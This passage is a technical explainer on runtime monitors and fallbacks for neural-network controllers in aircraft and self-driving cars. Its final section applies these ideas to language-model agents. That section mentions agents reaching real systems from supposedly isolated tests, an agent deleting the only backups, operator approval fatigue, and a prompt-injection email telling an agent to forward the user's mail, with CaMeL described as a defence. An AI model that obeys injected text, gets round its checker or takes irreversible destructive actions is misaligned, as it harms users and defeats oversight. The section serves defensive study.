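For example, suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometres. Most are large and obvious, and the monitor catches 90, which leaves ten accidents. Training then removes 70 of the obvious errors but introduces ten subtle ones. The new controller makes 40 dangerous errors, but the monitor catches 20, so accidents double to 20. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would still catch 90% of errors would have predicted four accidents.

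Littlewood and Rushby's bound still holds here because it does not depend on the monitor's catch rate. For an imperfect monitor, it includes all 100 errors before training and all 40 afterwards, and both figures are above the actual number of accidents. Training lowers the bound even though it makes the vehicle less safe, so the bound cannot show which of two networks is safer with a given monitor. To find that out, engineers have to test the new network and the monitor together.

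The simulations show that the effect is possible but don't measure how common it is on real roads. But learned components may be especially prone to it if engineers select or retrain them using tests with the monitor switched on. Errors that the monitor catches cause no accidents in those tests, so selection and retraining may do little to remove the errors it misses until those cause a crash.

### Measurement and judgement

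A test of 460,000 failure-free hours supports a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour for the component, without any assumption that the monitor is perfect. The same test on the complete system would support the same figure for the system. The further factor of 10,000 comes from q, the probability that the monitor is flawed, which nobody has measured. The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on the judgement that q is at most 1 in 10,000 and that shared failures are rarer still.

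More testing can replace some of that judgement, but a great deal of it is needed. If assessors accept a q of 10⁻² and no lower, the component must fail less than once in 10⁷ hours for the system to reach 10⁻⁹. Showing that would take 46 million failure-free hours, or about 5,250 years of operation. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running continuously could do it in just over six months, provided nobody retrained the network during that time.

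## What have simulations and flight tests shown?

Trials of surrounding stacks have so far been much too short to support failure rates like these. Most consist of a few flights or a set of simulated runs, often with a fault the engineers introduced on purpose. They can show whether a monitor detects a particular problem and whether the fallback takes over in time.

### A taxiing aircraft with badly trained networks

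Collins Aerospace built its taxiing demonstration with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, using Boeing's taxiing software. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, as in TaxiNet. To induce errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon.

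Three conventional programs also estimated the distance from the centreline.

- The satellite-navigation monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The stack uses this estimate when it can.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with ordinary edge and pattern detection. The stack uses it if satellite navigation is unavailable or has the larger error. It also corrects the satellite monitor's position.
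- The inertial monitor adds up measurements of acceleration, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The stack uses it only when both are unavailable.

This order makes sense because the errors accumulate at different rates. For example, if the measured sideways velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, the position estimate will be 3 m out after a minute. If the measured acceleration is wrong by 0.01 m/s², the estimate will be 0.5 m out after ten seconds but 18 m out after a minute.

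Cofer describes one program that selects the most trustworthy estimate and another that commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft can avoid some unnecessary halts. With the 2 m/s² braking assumed earlier, an aircraft needs 6.25 m to stop from 5 m/s but only 1.6 m from 2.5 m/s.

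A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but the stack uses it only to decide when the aircraft may recover from a slowdown or halt. This is a good use for an unreliable detector because, if it wrongly returns control to the network, the position monitors are still running and can intervene again.

The team gave each part of the architecture a contract and checked the contracts with AGREE. They also generated the selection and command programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. These proofs cover the logic of the stack, but the position estimates still depend on the sensors.

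The team's 2020 paper, *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reports that the stack kept the aircraft safe despite the network's defects. Cofer's presentation shows this in individual runs with and without the monitors, but gives no failure rate or count of needless stops.

The chosen defect also made the test easier, because training the network at the wrong time of day harms it but does not affect satellite navigation. A harder test would cut the aircraft's satellite signal in low sun, when glare could affect both the network and the computer-vision monitor.

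### Two aircraft on a collision course

Collins and Boeing then applied the same approach to avoiding other aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes Boeing's learned component, a neural network that plans a route around an intruder. The network learned by trial and error in about a million simulated encounters. The simulation was two-dimensional and deliberately restrictive. For example, the simulated aircraft could turn at only 3 degrees per second, while the real one, a Cessna 208 Caravan, can turn at 5. The real aircraft should therefore be able to fly any route the network plans.

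The network produces a list of waypoints 20 seconds apart, and the ordinary autopilot flies between them. This design is much easier to monitor than a network that moves the ailerons directly, because a conventional program can check the whole route before the aircraft follows any of it.

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its original route 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the two aircraft had started too close, and most of those conflicts were probably unavoidable. Osipychev and colleagues still concluded that the planner needs a safety layer. The encounters were also fairly simple. Each had a single intruder that never reacted, and the network received the intruder's exact position and speed.

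Cofer describes the safety layer that Collins added. When an alert arrives, the network and a conventional backup planner each generate a route. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The demonstration used a second aircraft as the intruder and included encounters from several directions, a moving storm, and a deliberately defective network.

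Boeing demonstrated its planner on a Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a later paper, and Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of flights or how often the monitor chose the backup. The demonstrations therefore show that the design can run on a real aircraft, but they don't provide a success rate.

In a separate analysis, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev found a defect in Boeing's network that nobody had introduced deliberately. They used Marabou, a tool that either proves a property for every input in a given range or finds an input that violates it. Cofer reports that the network always turned away when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, but failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

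A monitor that predicted both paths should reject such a route, but at that distance the backup planner may also fail to find a safe one. The stack therefore protects the aircraft only if the alert arrives while there is still room to turn.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic pull-up system, has the longest operational record of the aircraft overrides described here. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says it developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. Skoog's timeline in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces the research from an experimental F-16 to small unmanned aircraft and light aeroplanes.

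Collisions with the ground are the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Hard manoeuvres can disorient pilots or knock them unconscious, so they may be unable to save themselves.

The system's record is useful evidence for runtime assurance because the same pull-up could rescue an aircraft flown by a neural network, though that aircraft might need rescuing much more often than one flown by a pilot.

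For example, suppose pilots need rescuing once in 100,000 flight hours, and the override fails in one rescue out of 100. The aircraft will crash once in ten million hours. If a network needs rescuing every ten hours, the same override will allow a crash every 1,000 hours. You couldn't see this problem by counting the aircraft saved, since the less reliable network would also produce more successful rescues.

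The priorities might also be different for a network. If the no-bypass condition holds, a network can't turn the override off as an annoyed pilot might, so designers could rank preventing collisions above avoiding interference and make the override act earlier. Doing no harm would still have to come first, because a violent recovery can injure people or damage the aircraft.

### Learned pilots and overrides on the X-62A

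The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that can fly under the control of experimental software. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the aircraft has flown with learned pilots in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. One team took a new type of neural network from training to live flight in six months. The paper notes that the aircraft had not integrated real-world sensors or faced uncooperative adversaries, so the flights provide little evidence of how a learned pilot would cope with unreliable information about its opponent.

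*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the aircraft's own safeguards, which confine experimental software to part of the normal flight envelope. If the speed, angle of attack or another measurement goes outside the limits, the aircraft disconnects the software and a safety pilot takes over.

Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual override, called Guardrails, on the same aircraft. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It calculates how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit and whether it would end in a state that the backup could maintain. It then blends the pilot's command, u_p, with the backup's command, u_b:

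u = (1 − λ)u_p + λu_b

When the aircraft is well within its limits, λ is zero and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1 and the backup gradually takes over. For example, if the pilot commands 6g and the backup commands 1g, the aircraft will pull 5g when λ is 0.2. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, Guardrails doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem. It also doesn't have to calculate how the safety margin changes with every part of the aircraft's state, which is difficult for a detailed aircraft model.

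Over five flights, Singletary and colleagues ran 14 tests of limits on acceleration, altitude and position, separately and in combination. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. The team believes this was the first time a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft had flown with a controller based on control barrier functions.

Fourteen successes are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests were a random sample of real situations, they would show with 99% confidence only that the override fails less than 28% of the time. The tests are more useful for checking the aircraft model behind the guarantee.

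The untrusted component was also a human pilot, who tried to break the limits. That is a good test of an override, but a neural network could change its commands faster and in stranger combinations. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network commanded straight and level flight while a related override had to steer the aircraft away from another one. The engineers had designed the override with a simple aircraft model, then tested it on a more detailed X-62A model derived from flight data. The simulation tested whether the override could handle this change of model, but not whether it could handle a network set up to cause a collision.

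### The hazards of a Have Leash test

Hobbs and colleagues examined a proposed flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A safety filter would keep the two apart and inside the test area. The test aircraft would be either the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot on board.

The analysis identified six hazards:

1. The aircraft gets too close to another aircraft or the ground.
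2. It goes out of control.
3. It leaves its permitted airspace.
4. It manoeuvres violently enough to injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.
5. It loses the test data.
6. It fails to carry out the planned operation.

The filter's two constraints, on separation and location, address only some of the hazards on this list. The aircraft's envelope monitor and the safety pilot must handle much of the rest. The filter could even cause the fourth hazard by commanding too sharp a turn to avoid the other aircraft.

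Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to operate within the envelope monitor's limits. If an avoidance manoeuvre exceeded those limits, the monitor would disconnect the filter while it was avoiding a collision. The limits also leave the safety pilot some room to recover the aircraft.

The analysis also lists 14 scenarios that could lead to a hazard, including loss of satellite navigation, loss of communication and a distracted pilot. If the filter stops receiving the lead aircraft's position, it can no longer calculate the separation, even if its program is correct. The plan reduces these risks by requiring daylight, good visibility and pre-planned manoeuvres by the lead aircraft. The 2022 paper was written before the system was developed, so it contains safety requirements, not flight results.

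### Training with the override on

Have Leash would also compare a network trained with the override active and one trained without it. An active override can prevent accidents during training, which is especially valuable on a real vehicle, but the network may come to depend on it.

Suppose a learned controller drives towards an obstacle during training, and the override brakes. If the controller receives the same reward as it would for braking itself, training does little to teach it to brake. Engineers can subtract reward for each intervention, but if they subtract too much, the controller may learn to stay so far from obstacles that it can't complete its task.

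Dependence doesn't invalidate the induction proof, but it removes the extra margin that a cautious controller provides when one of the monitor's assumptions is wrong, as on the wet road.

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports tests that used drones to demonstrate networks trained to inspect a spacecraft. An override enforced several limits on the vehicle's position and velocity. These tests are closer to the intended use than a test with a human pilot, but engineers can't tell from safe behaviour with the override on whether a network depends on it. To find out, they need to turn the override off, preferably in simulation, and compare networks trained with and without it.

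Hobbs and colleagues also propose training the network to follow softer rules that the filter doesn't enforce. For example, when the aircraft is within 500 feet of the leader, its nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail. If the network learns this rule, the filter will have to intervene less often.

### When every right answer is already known

Safety Nets are the most favourable case for a learned component because engineers already have a table of the right answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The full system needs at least 4 GiB of memory for its tables, while one current flight management computer has 512 MB. The neural network is meant to reproduce the table in less memory.

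The method has four steps.

1. Engineers train the network on every point in the table. They want it to memorise the answers, so they don't need separate test data.
2. They run the trained network on every point and compare its answers with the table.
3. They store the points it gets wrong in a smaller correction table, along with the right answers.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest point. It uses the correction table if that point is there and the network if it isn't.

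Christensen and colleagues built separate systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance, each with several small networks.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
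| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The complete system gives the right answer at every point, whatever the network outputs. A worse network needs a larger correction table. If engineers retrain the network, they can repeat the comparison and generate a new table automatically.

Both systems are much smaller than the 4 GiB figure for ACAS X itself, but the comparison is misleading because the tested versions cover far fewer situations. For example, the horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. In both cases, a plain list of the right answers would be smaller than the Safety Net that replaced it. At one byte per point, the list would take only about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one.

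Christensen and colleagues estimate that better packing could reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but they caution that the sizes they report don't predict the size of a production system. They estimate that each part of a full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points, more than 20,000 times as many as in their version. The experiment shows how to correct a network's errors, but it doesn't demonstrate the memory savings at full scale.

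The guarantee also applies only to points in the table, and real aircraft are usually between them. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that is an error of nearly 800 feet in the intruder's position. The system will give the right answer for the rounded position, but that answer might be wrong for the actual one.

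Rounding ensures that the network receives only inputs engineers have checked. Given exact measurements instead, the network could be right at two neighbouring points and wrong between them. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked continuous regions of inputs for networks trained from a similar table and found thousands of unsafe answers.

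A stronger method examines whole regions and how the aircraft could move through them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) used it to prove that some horizontal and vertical networks were safe. The proof covers all positions within the stated limits and addresses whether the aircraft could collide, not just whether the network matches a table. But it relies on limits to how the aircraft move, and relaxing those limits made some encounters potentially unsafe.

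### What the trials have in common

| System | Untrusted component | Information the stack relies on | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing demonstration | Neural network | Satellite, conventional vision or inertial position estimates | Slow down or stop |
| Collision avoidance | Neural network | Positions and predicted paths of both aircraft | Route from a conventional planner |
| Auto GCAS | Human pilot | Aircraft position and terrain map | Roll level and pull up |
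| Guardrails | Human pilot | Aircraft measurements and a model of its motion | Backup manoeuvre |
| Safety Nets | Neural network | Measurements rounded to a point in the table | Stored right answer |

In each case, engineers could define the hazard or the right answer precisely, and the stack had information about the situation that didn't come from the learned component. Each system also had a safe fallback when it rejected the component's output, at least if it acted early enough. The driving simulations of Synergistic Simplex had similar advantages because the lidar worked and the car could stop.

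The test aircraft also relied on its pilots to handle situations the software didn't cover. Under the Have Leash plan, the pilots are to take control and end the test if conditions go outside those the engineers foresaw. This depends on somebody noticing when that happens. An unmanned aircraft would need another way to detect such conditions and a fallback that works without a pilot on board.

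## How far does the approach work for self-driving cars?

A driverless taxi has no test pilot to take over, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can usually stop. Carmakers also have their own rules on how much evidence each part needs. As written, these rules allow more freedom than aviation's to put an unproven neural network behind a monitor.

### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. For each hazard, engineers set a safety goal and give it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's lettering. A rating of QM (quality management) is below A and requires only normal good practice.

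An ASIL depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and whether a driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. Only a hazard with the worst rating on all three gets ASIL D.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, a failure that could be fatal and could happen on any journey. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. If engineers judge that most drivers would brake in time, they rate the hazard ASIL C. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its operating domain, so they can't count on anyone to brake, and they rate the same hazard ASIL D.

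Engineers can split a requirement between two independent elements and develop each to a lower level. ISO 26262 calls this decomposition.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and no single cause may make both fail. The split does not change the targets for random hardware faults.

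The first split suits runtime assurance well. Under ISO 26262, the network could be at QM if an independent monitor and fallback met the safety goal at ASIL D, whereas aviation does not let a network that could contribute to a catastrophe drop below level C, even behind a level A monitor. But if the safety goal is to avoid hitting anything, the monitor has to detect obstacles without the network's help.

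### Hazards without a malfunction

A network that misses a dark truck in poor light may be running exactly as built. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger them, such as low sun, and test how the car behaves. They then improve the system or restrict its operating domain, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. As an example, the chipmaker NVIDIA writes in its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* that a car must only rarely fail to detect a pedestrian in its path.

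ISO 21448 has no equivalent of ASILs, so developers must set and justify their own targets. The standard also applies to the monitor, because a monitor that cannot detect a truck is as much a hazard as the network, even if the monitor's code is flawless and meets ASIL D.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, covers the safety requirements on a model, the data used to train and test it, and the evidence that it meets the requirements, much like learning assurance in aviation. Researchers had already begun to organise such evidence around known weaknesses of neural networks, or "safety concerns", which *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes as well aligned with ISO 21448.

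### Two driving programs in one car

NVIDIA announced Halos, its safety system for self-driving vehicles, in March 2025. Halos covers chips, an operating system, driving software and testing tools. An overview from NVIDIA (2025) shows two driving programs. One is an end-to-end model, a large neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path. The other is a modular stack, with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. The car follows either the model's plan, once validated, or a fallback plan.

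The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design. Kani calls the second program a "parallel classical safety stack" in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. According to the technology site TechDefused, a "policy and safety evaluator" selects which of the two is active at any moment.

This resembles Simplex, but accounts differ on how the car chooses between the plans. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path. A Simplex monitor would first reject any path that failed a fixed safety check, however comfortable it was. Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA Alpamayo and the AI case for L4 autonomy*, a blog post from a software supplier, says that each stack "continuously bounds the other". If the neural network can overrule the conventional stack, the safety case also needs evidence about the network.

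The CLA's driver must also supervise the system. The car's record on the road will therefore reflect the driver's corrections as well as the modular stack's, so it cannot show how safe the car would be without a driver.

### What the assessors examined

NVIDIA's documents name two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The table shows what each assessed, according to NVIDIA.

| What was assessed | Assessor | Standard and result |
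|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0, the operating system | TÜV SÜD | Certified to ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Core development processes | TÜV SÜD | Certified to ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Orin chip | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262: ASIL D for design errors, ASIL B for random faults |
| Orin board, and the board and chip together | TÜV SÜD | Concept assessment against ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Cybersecurity engineering process | TÜV SÜD | Certified to ISO/SAE 21434 |
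| DRIVE AV, the driving software | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems |
| Safety planning and test strategy for the Level 4 system | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

The last two rows come closest to driving. But NVIDIA does not report an ASIL for DRIVE AV, and the final assessment covered plans for making the Level 4 system safe, not its performance. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* (Topan, Anand and colleagues) adds that NVIDIA demonstrated the relevant competencies during that assessment.

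NVIDIA describes safeguards for the rest of the design without naming a certificate. In its account of Halos OS, the newer software platform, NVIDIA mentions rule-based guardrails "designed to behave within defined bounds" and a program that builds a model of the car's surroundings, but does not identify an assessor or an ASIL for either. NVIDIA's lists include no ASIL certificate for the end-to-end model or the check on its plans. TechDefused reports NVIDIA as saying that every line of code, chip and system in the CLA is safety certified, which goes well beyond those lists.

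Certificates also apply to particular versions. Burke reports in *Safe Travels* that TÜV SÜD certified an earlier release, DRIVE OS 5.2, to ASIL B. NVIDIA's newer Thor computer runs DriveOS 7, according to the company's *Take It for a Spin*, so the certificate for 6.0 does not by itself cover that version. NVIDIA says Halos Core, the next generation of the operating system, is certified and complies with ASIL D, but does not say who certified it.

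NVIDIA also has a laboratory that inspects its partners' products. The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, an American accreditation board, classes the laboratory as a "second party" body rather than an independent third party. The laboratory reviews documents, often against NVIDIA's own safety manuals, though for AI it works directly from ISO/PAS 8800 and a related technical report. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the laboratory's reports and certificates support independent certification.

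### Why an ASIL D operating system does not make the model ASIL D

ASILs apply to safety requirements and to the parts that must meet them. The operating system's requirements include keeping programs apart and running them on time. If the driving model fails to detect a truck and plans a path through it, the operating system can meet all of these requirements and still deliver the plan to the steering intact and on time.

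Halos Core also includes safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT, which NVIDIA's chips use to run neural networks. That support concerns how the chip runs a network, not what the network has learned.

The operating system's certificate makes it easier to develop the model to a lower ASIL. When programs with different levels share a computer, ISO 26262 requires engineers to develop all of them to the highest level among them, unless they can show that the less rigorously developed programs cannot interfere with the others. An ASIL D operating system can keep a QM driving model from corrupting ASIL D braking software on the same computer.

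### What the two stacks may share

The parallel stack can catch the model's mistakes only if it perceives the road independently. Kani says the stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, but does not say which sensors or neural networks are separate.

A "classical" stack may also include machine learning. NVIDIA's safety report describes a modular system whose perception combines deep learning with traditional signal processing. The system runs more than 20 neural networks at once, and its planner uses the perception output. TechDefused says the whole stack in the CLA is traceable. If that stack uses similar perception, its planning rules may be traceable, but its neural networks are not traceable in the sense that DO-178C requires.

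The amount of sharing determines how much protection the second stack gives.

- **Sensors:** If both stacks use the same camera, glare can hide a pedestrian from both. RoboHorizon reports that a demonstration in San Francisco used only cameras and radar, so the second stack could not have used a lidar detector like the one in Perception Simplex.
- **Maps:** If both trust a map that omits a new stop sign, neither may expect one. The demonstration avoided high-definition maps, which removes one possible shared error.
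- **Learned perception:** If both get their obstacle list from one network, an obstacle missing from that list is missing from both plans.
- **Computer:** RoboHorizon says both stacks ran on one Orin chip. Partitioning can keep their software apart, but a fault that stops the chip stops both.

If the model and its monitor depend on the same perception network, they are not independent, so engineers cannot use ASIL decomposition to lower that network's level. The network would need the full ASIL of the safety goal.

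NVIDIA uses several types of sensor and tracks objects across successive images, and both should help when one sensor or image is wrong.

### What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, puts conventional rules around the planner. Its mathematics is public, so anyone can check it. The distance rule used earlier for a stationary obstacle becomes less demanding when the car in front is moving, because that car also needs room to stop:

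gap ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b − w²/2c

Here w is the front car's speed, c is its maximum braking deceleration, and T is now the response time. The other symbols mean the same as before. If the right-hand side is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². With the earlier figures of 0.1 s, 2 m/s² and 6 m/s² for the car behind, the first three terms total 20.8 m. The front car needs 14.1 m to stop, so the required gap is 6.7 m.

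If the car behind keeps this distance and brakes as the rule requires, it will not hit the car in front. RSS also has rules for cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. These rules prevent a car that follows them from causing certain kinds of crash, but other drivers can still hit it.

The calculation depends on accurate perception. If the front car is travelling at 10 m/s but the sensors report 15 m/s, the rule requires a gap of only 6.7 m instead of the correct 14.5 m. If the perception system misses the car altogether, the rule has no gap to check. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this problem and propose combining sensing systems whose errors are nearly independent, but it is hard to show that the errors are nearly independent.

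The rule also depends on assumptions about other road users, such as how hard the car in front can brake. A separate standard, IEEE 2846, deals with such assumptions. Cautious assumptions make the car leave larger gaps, which other drivers may move into.

### How often do the checks intervene or fail?

The only indication of how well the approach works in Halos comes from NVIDIA. RoboHorizon reports that Sarah Tariq, a vice president at the company, said the system usually chooses the AI's path. NVIDIA's safety report and Halos overview give no figures for how often the modular stack overrules the model, misses an error or stops the car needlessly.

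Euro NCAP, the independent European safety-rating body, named the CLA the best performer of 2025, and RoboHorizon reports that the car scored 85% for safety assistance. The safety assistance tests cover functions such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. They show that these functions work well in set scenarios, but they do not measure how well one driving stack checks the other.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) provides independent evidence on monitors in general, though only from a simple driving simulator. Tsai and Hariri gave a car faulty instructions that could make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its fuel, then tested several monitors in 108 runs each.

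| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Collision check on planned paths | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Check on whether a mission rule is broken now | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of driving safety and mission rules | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Simplex was bound to score zero on detection because its rules covered driving safety and not the mission. The monitor in the fourth row detected many faults, but the car completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, because it often acted too late to save the mission. With the best monitor, which looked ahead as the switching rule does, the car still failed 27% of its missions.

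Most of the faulty commands came from a rule-based planner, so these percentages do not predict how often a monitor would catch a neural network's mistakes on a real road.

Topan and colleagues estimate that human drivers cause a death about once every one to ten million hours of driving, and suggest a target ten times stricter for self-driving cars. By their rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this target would take 30 million to 300 million hours without a fatal failure. They therefore combine road tests with simulation, and replay recorded drives to check that the simulator gives the same results as the road.

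One illustrative requirement for a Level 4 car allows one camera error relevant to lane changes every 10,000 hours. To reach one death in ten million hours, other sensors, the monitor and luck would have to keep all but one in 1,000 of those errors from being fatal, and the same fog could make all three less likely to do so.

In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Halos SAFE, a framework for collecting this kind of evidence. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* points out that it is not a certification and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. The European projects using NVIDIA's Hyperion platform will not supply much road evidence for some time. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that none was yet running as a full commercial service.

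### Stopping in traffic

When a Level 2 system detects a fault, it can return control to the driver. NVIDIA's safety report says a car at Level 3 or 4 must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop.

A fallback that brakes in the current lane needs little information, but it can leave the car blocking a motorway, a tunnel or an ambulance's route. Pulling over is usually safer for everyone else, but the fallback must then find the edge of the road and check for cyclists. That may require the same kind of learned perception that the monitor was supposed to guard against.

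A sudden stop is also dangerous for the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and the front car brakes needlessly at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a relative speed of 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Under RSS, the driver behind was following too closely and is responsible. The front car can therefore cause a crash by braking needlessly while still obeying its safety rule.

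Needless braking can be common across a large fleet even if each car rarely does it. Another of Topan and colleagues' illustrative requirements allows a Level 2 car one false emergency braking at high speed every 10,000 hours. NVIDIA (2025) says Uber is aiming for 100,000 autonomous vehicles. If each drove ten hours a day and braked falsely at that rate, the fleet would have 100 false brakings a day.

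If the front car in the example braked more gently, at 3 m/s², the driver behind would stop in time, with at least 8 m to spare. But a fallback that always braked this gently would need a gap of 40 m from a stationary obstacle instead of 20.8 m. The monitor would have to act sooner, with less information about whether the obstacle was real, so it would probably cause more needless braking.

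## How far does the approach work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it read files, send email, make payments or change the settings of other computers. The model reads a request, chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses the next call. When something unexpected happens, the agent often has no action as dependably safe as slowing down is for a driverless car.

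### From steering commands to tool calls

The parts of a surrounding stack correspond to parts of an agent as follows.

| In a vehicle | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Steering or acceleration command | Tool call, such as "send this file to this address" |
| Monitor | Conventional program that checks each call against written policies |
| Fallback | Refuse the call, or ask a person |
| No-bypass condition | The agent can act only through calls that the program has checked |
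| Recoverable set | Usually no equivalent |

Agents are easier to monitor than cars in one respect. A tool call names the tool and lists its arguments, so the checker can read which account a payment goes to from the call instead of inferring it from camera images.

The no-bypass condition is harder to meet, because an agent that can browse the web or run its own programs has many possible ways around the checker. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that in 2026 agents reached real organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. Developers therefore have to demonstrate that the condition holds.

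The last row of the table shows a deeper problem. Engineers could calculate the braking monitor's recoverable set because physics relates speed to stopping distance. No equation predicts what a colleague will do after reading an email, or which other programs will fail when a setting changes. Without a model of how the world responds, the induction proof can't be completed, so the checker can ensure that each call obeys the policy but not that a series of permitted calls ends well.

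Agents that deal with physical systems can be an exception. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics program makes the final decision. This design suits a task such as predicting whether two satellites will collide, because orbital mechanics provides a model of how they move, while an office assistant has no comparable model of its environment.

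Many tool calls are also irreversible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. The agent finds a folder called "active" among the backups, misunderstands the name, and deletes the only backups that could restore the database. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it. A fallback cannot recover the files once they are deleted.

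Designers can sometimes create a fallback by changing the tool. For example, a delete command could move files to a holding area for 30 days, which gives people time to notice a mistake. That won't work for a message that someone has already read.

Refusing a call can also do harm. If an agent cancels a traveller's hotel booking to make a better one, and the checker refuses the new booking, the traveller has no room. If an agent tries to disconnect an infected computer from a network, a refusal may let the infection spread.

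The checker can request a person's approval instead, but people are not a reliable fallback if it does so too often. Willison (2025) warns in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who face constant requests for approval may start saying yes to everything. Similarly, He and Yu expect operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour to start approving everything.

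### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Agents read text written by strangers, and a language model may treat an instruction in that text as if it came from the user. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail to the sender.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a surrounding stack designed to stop such attacks. Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

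1. A "privileged" language model reads the request and writes a plan as a short program: get the latest email, extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address. It never reads the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the email.
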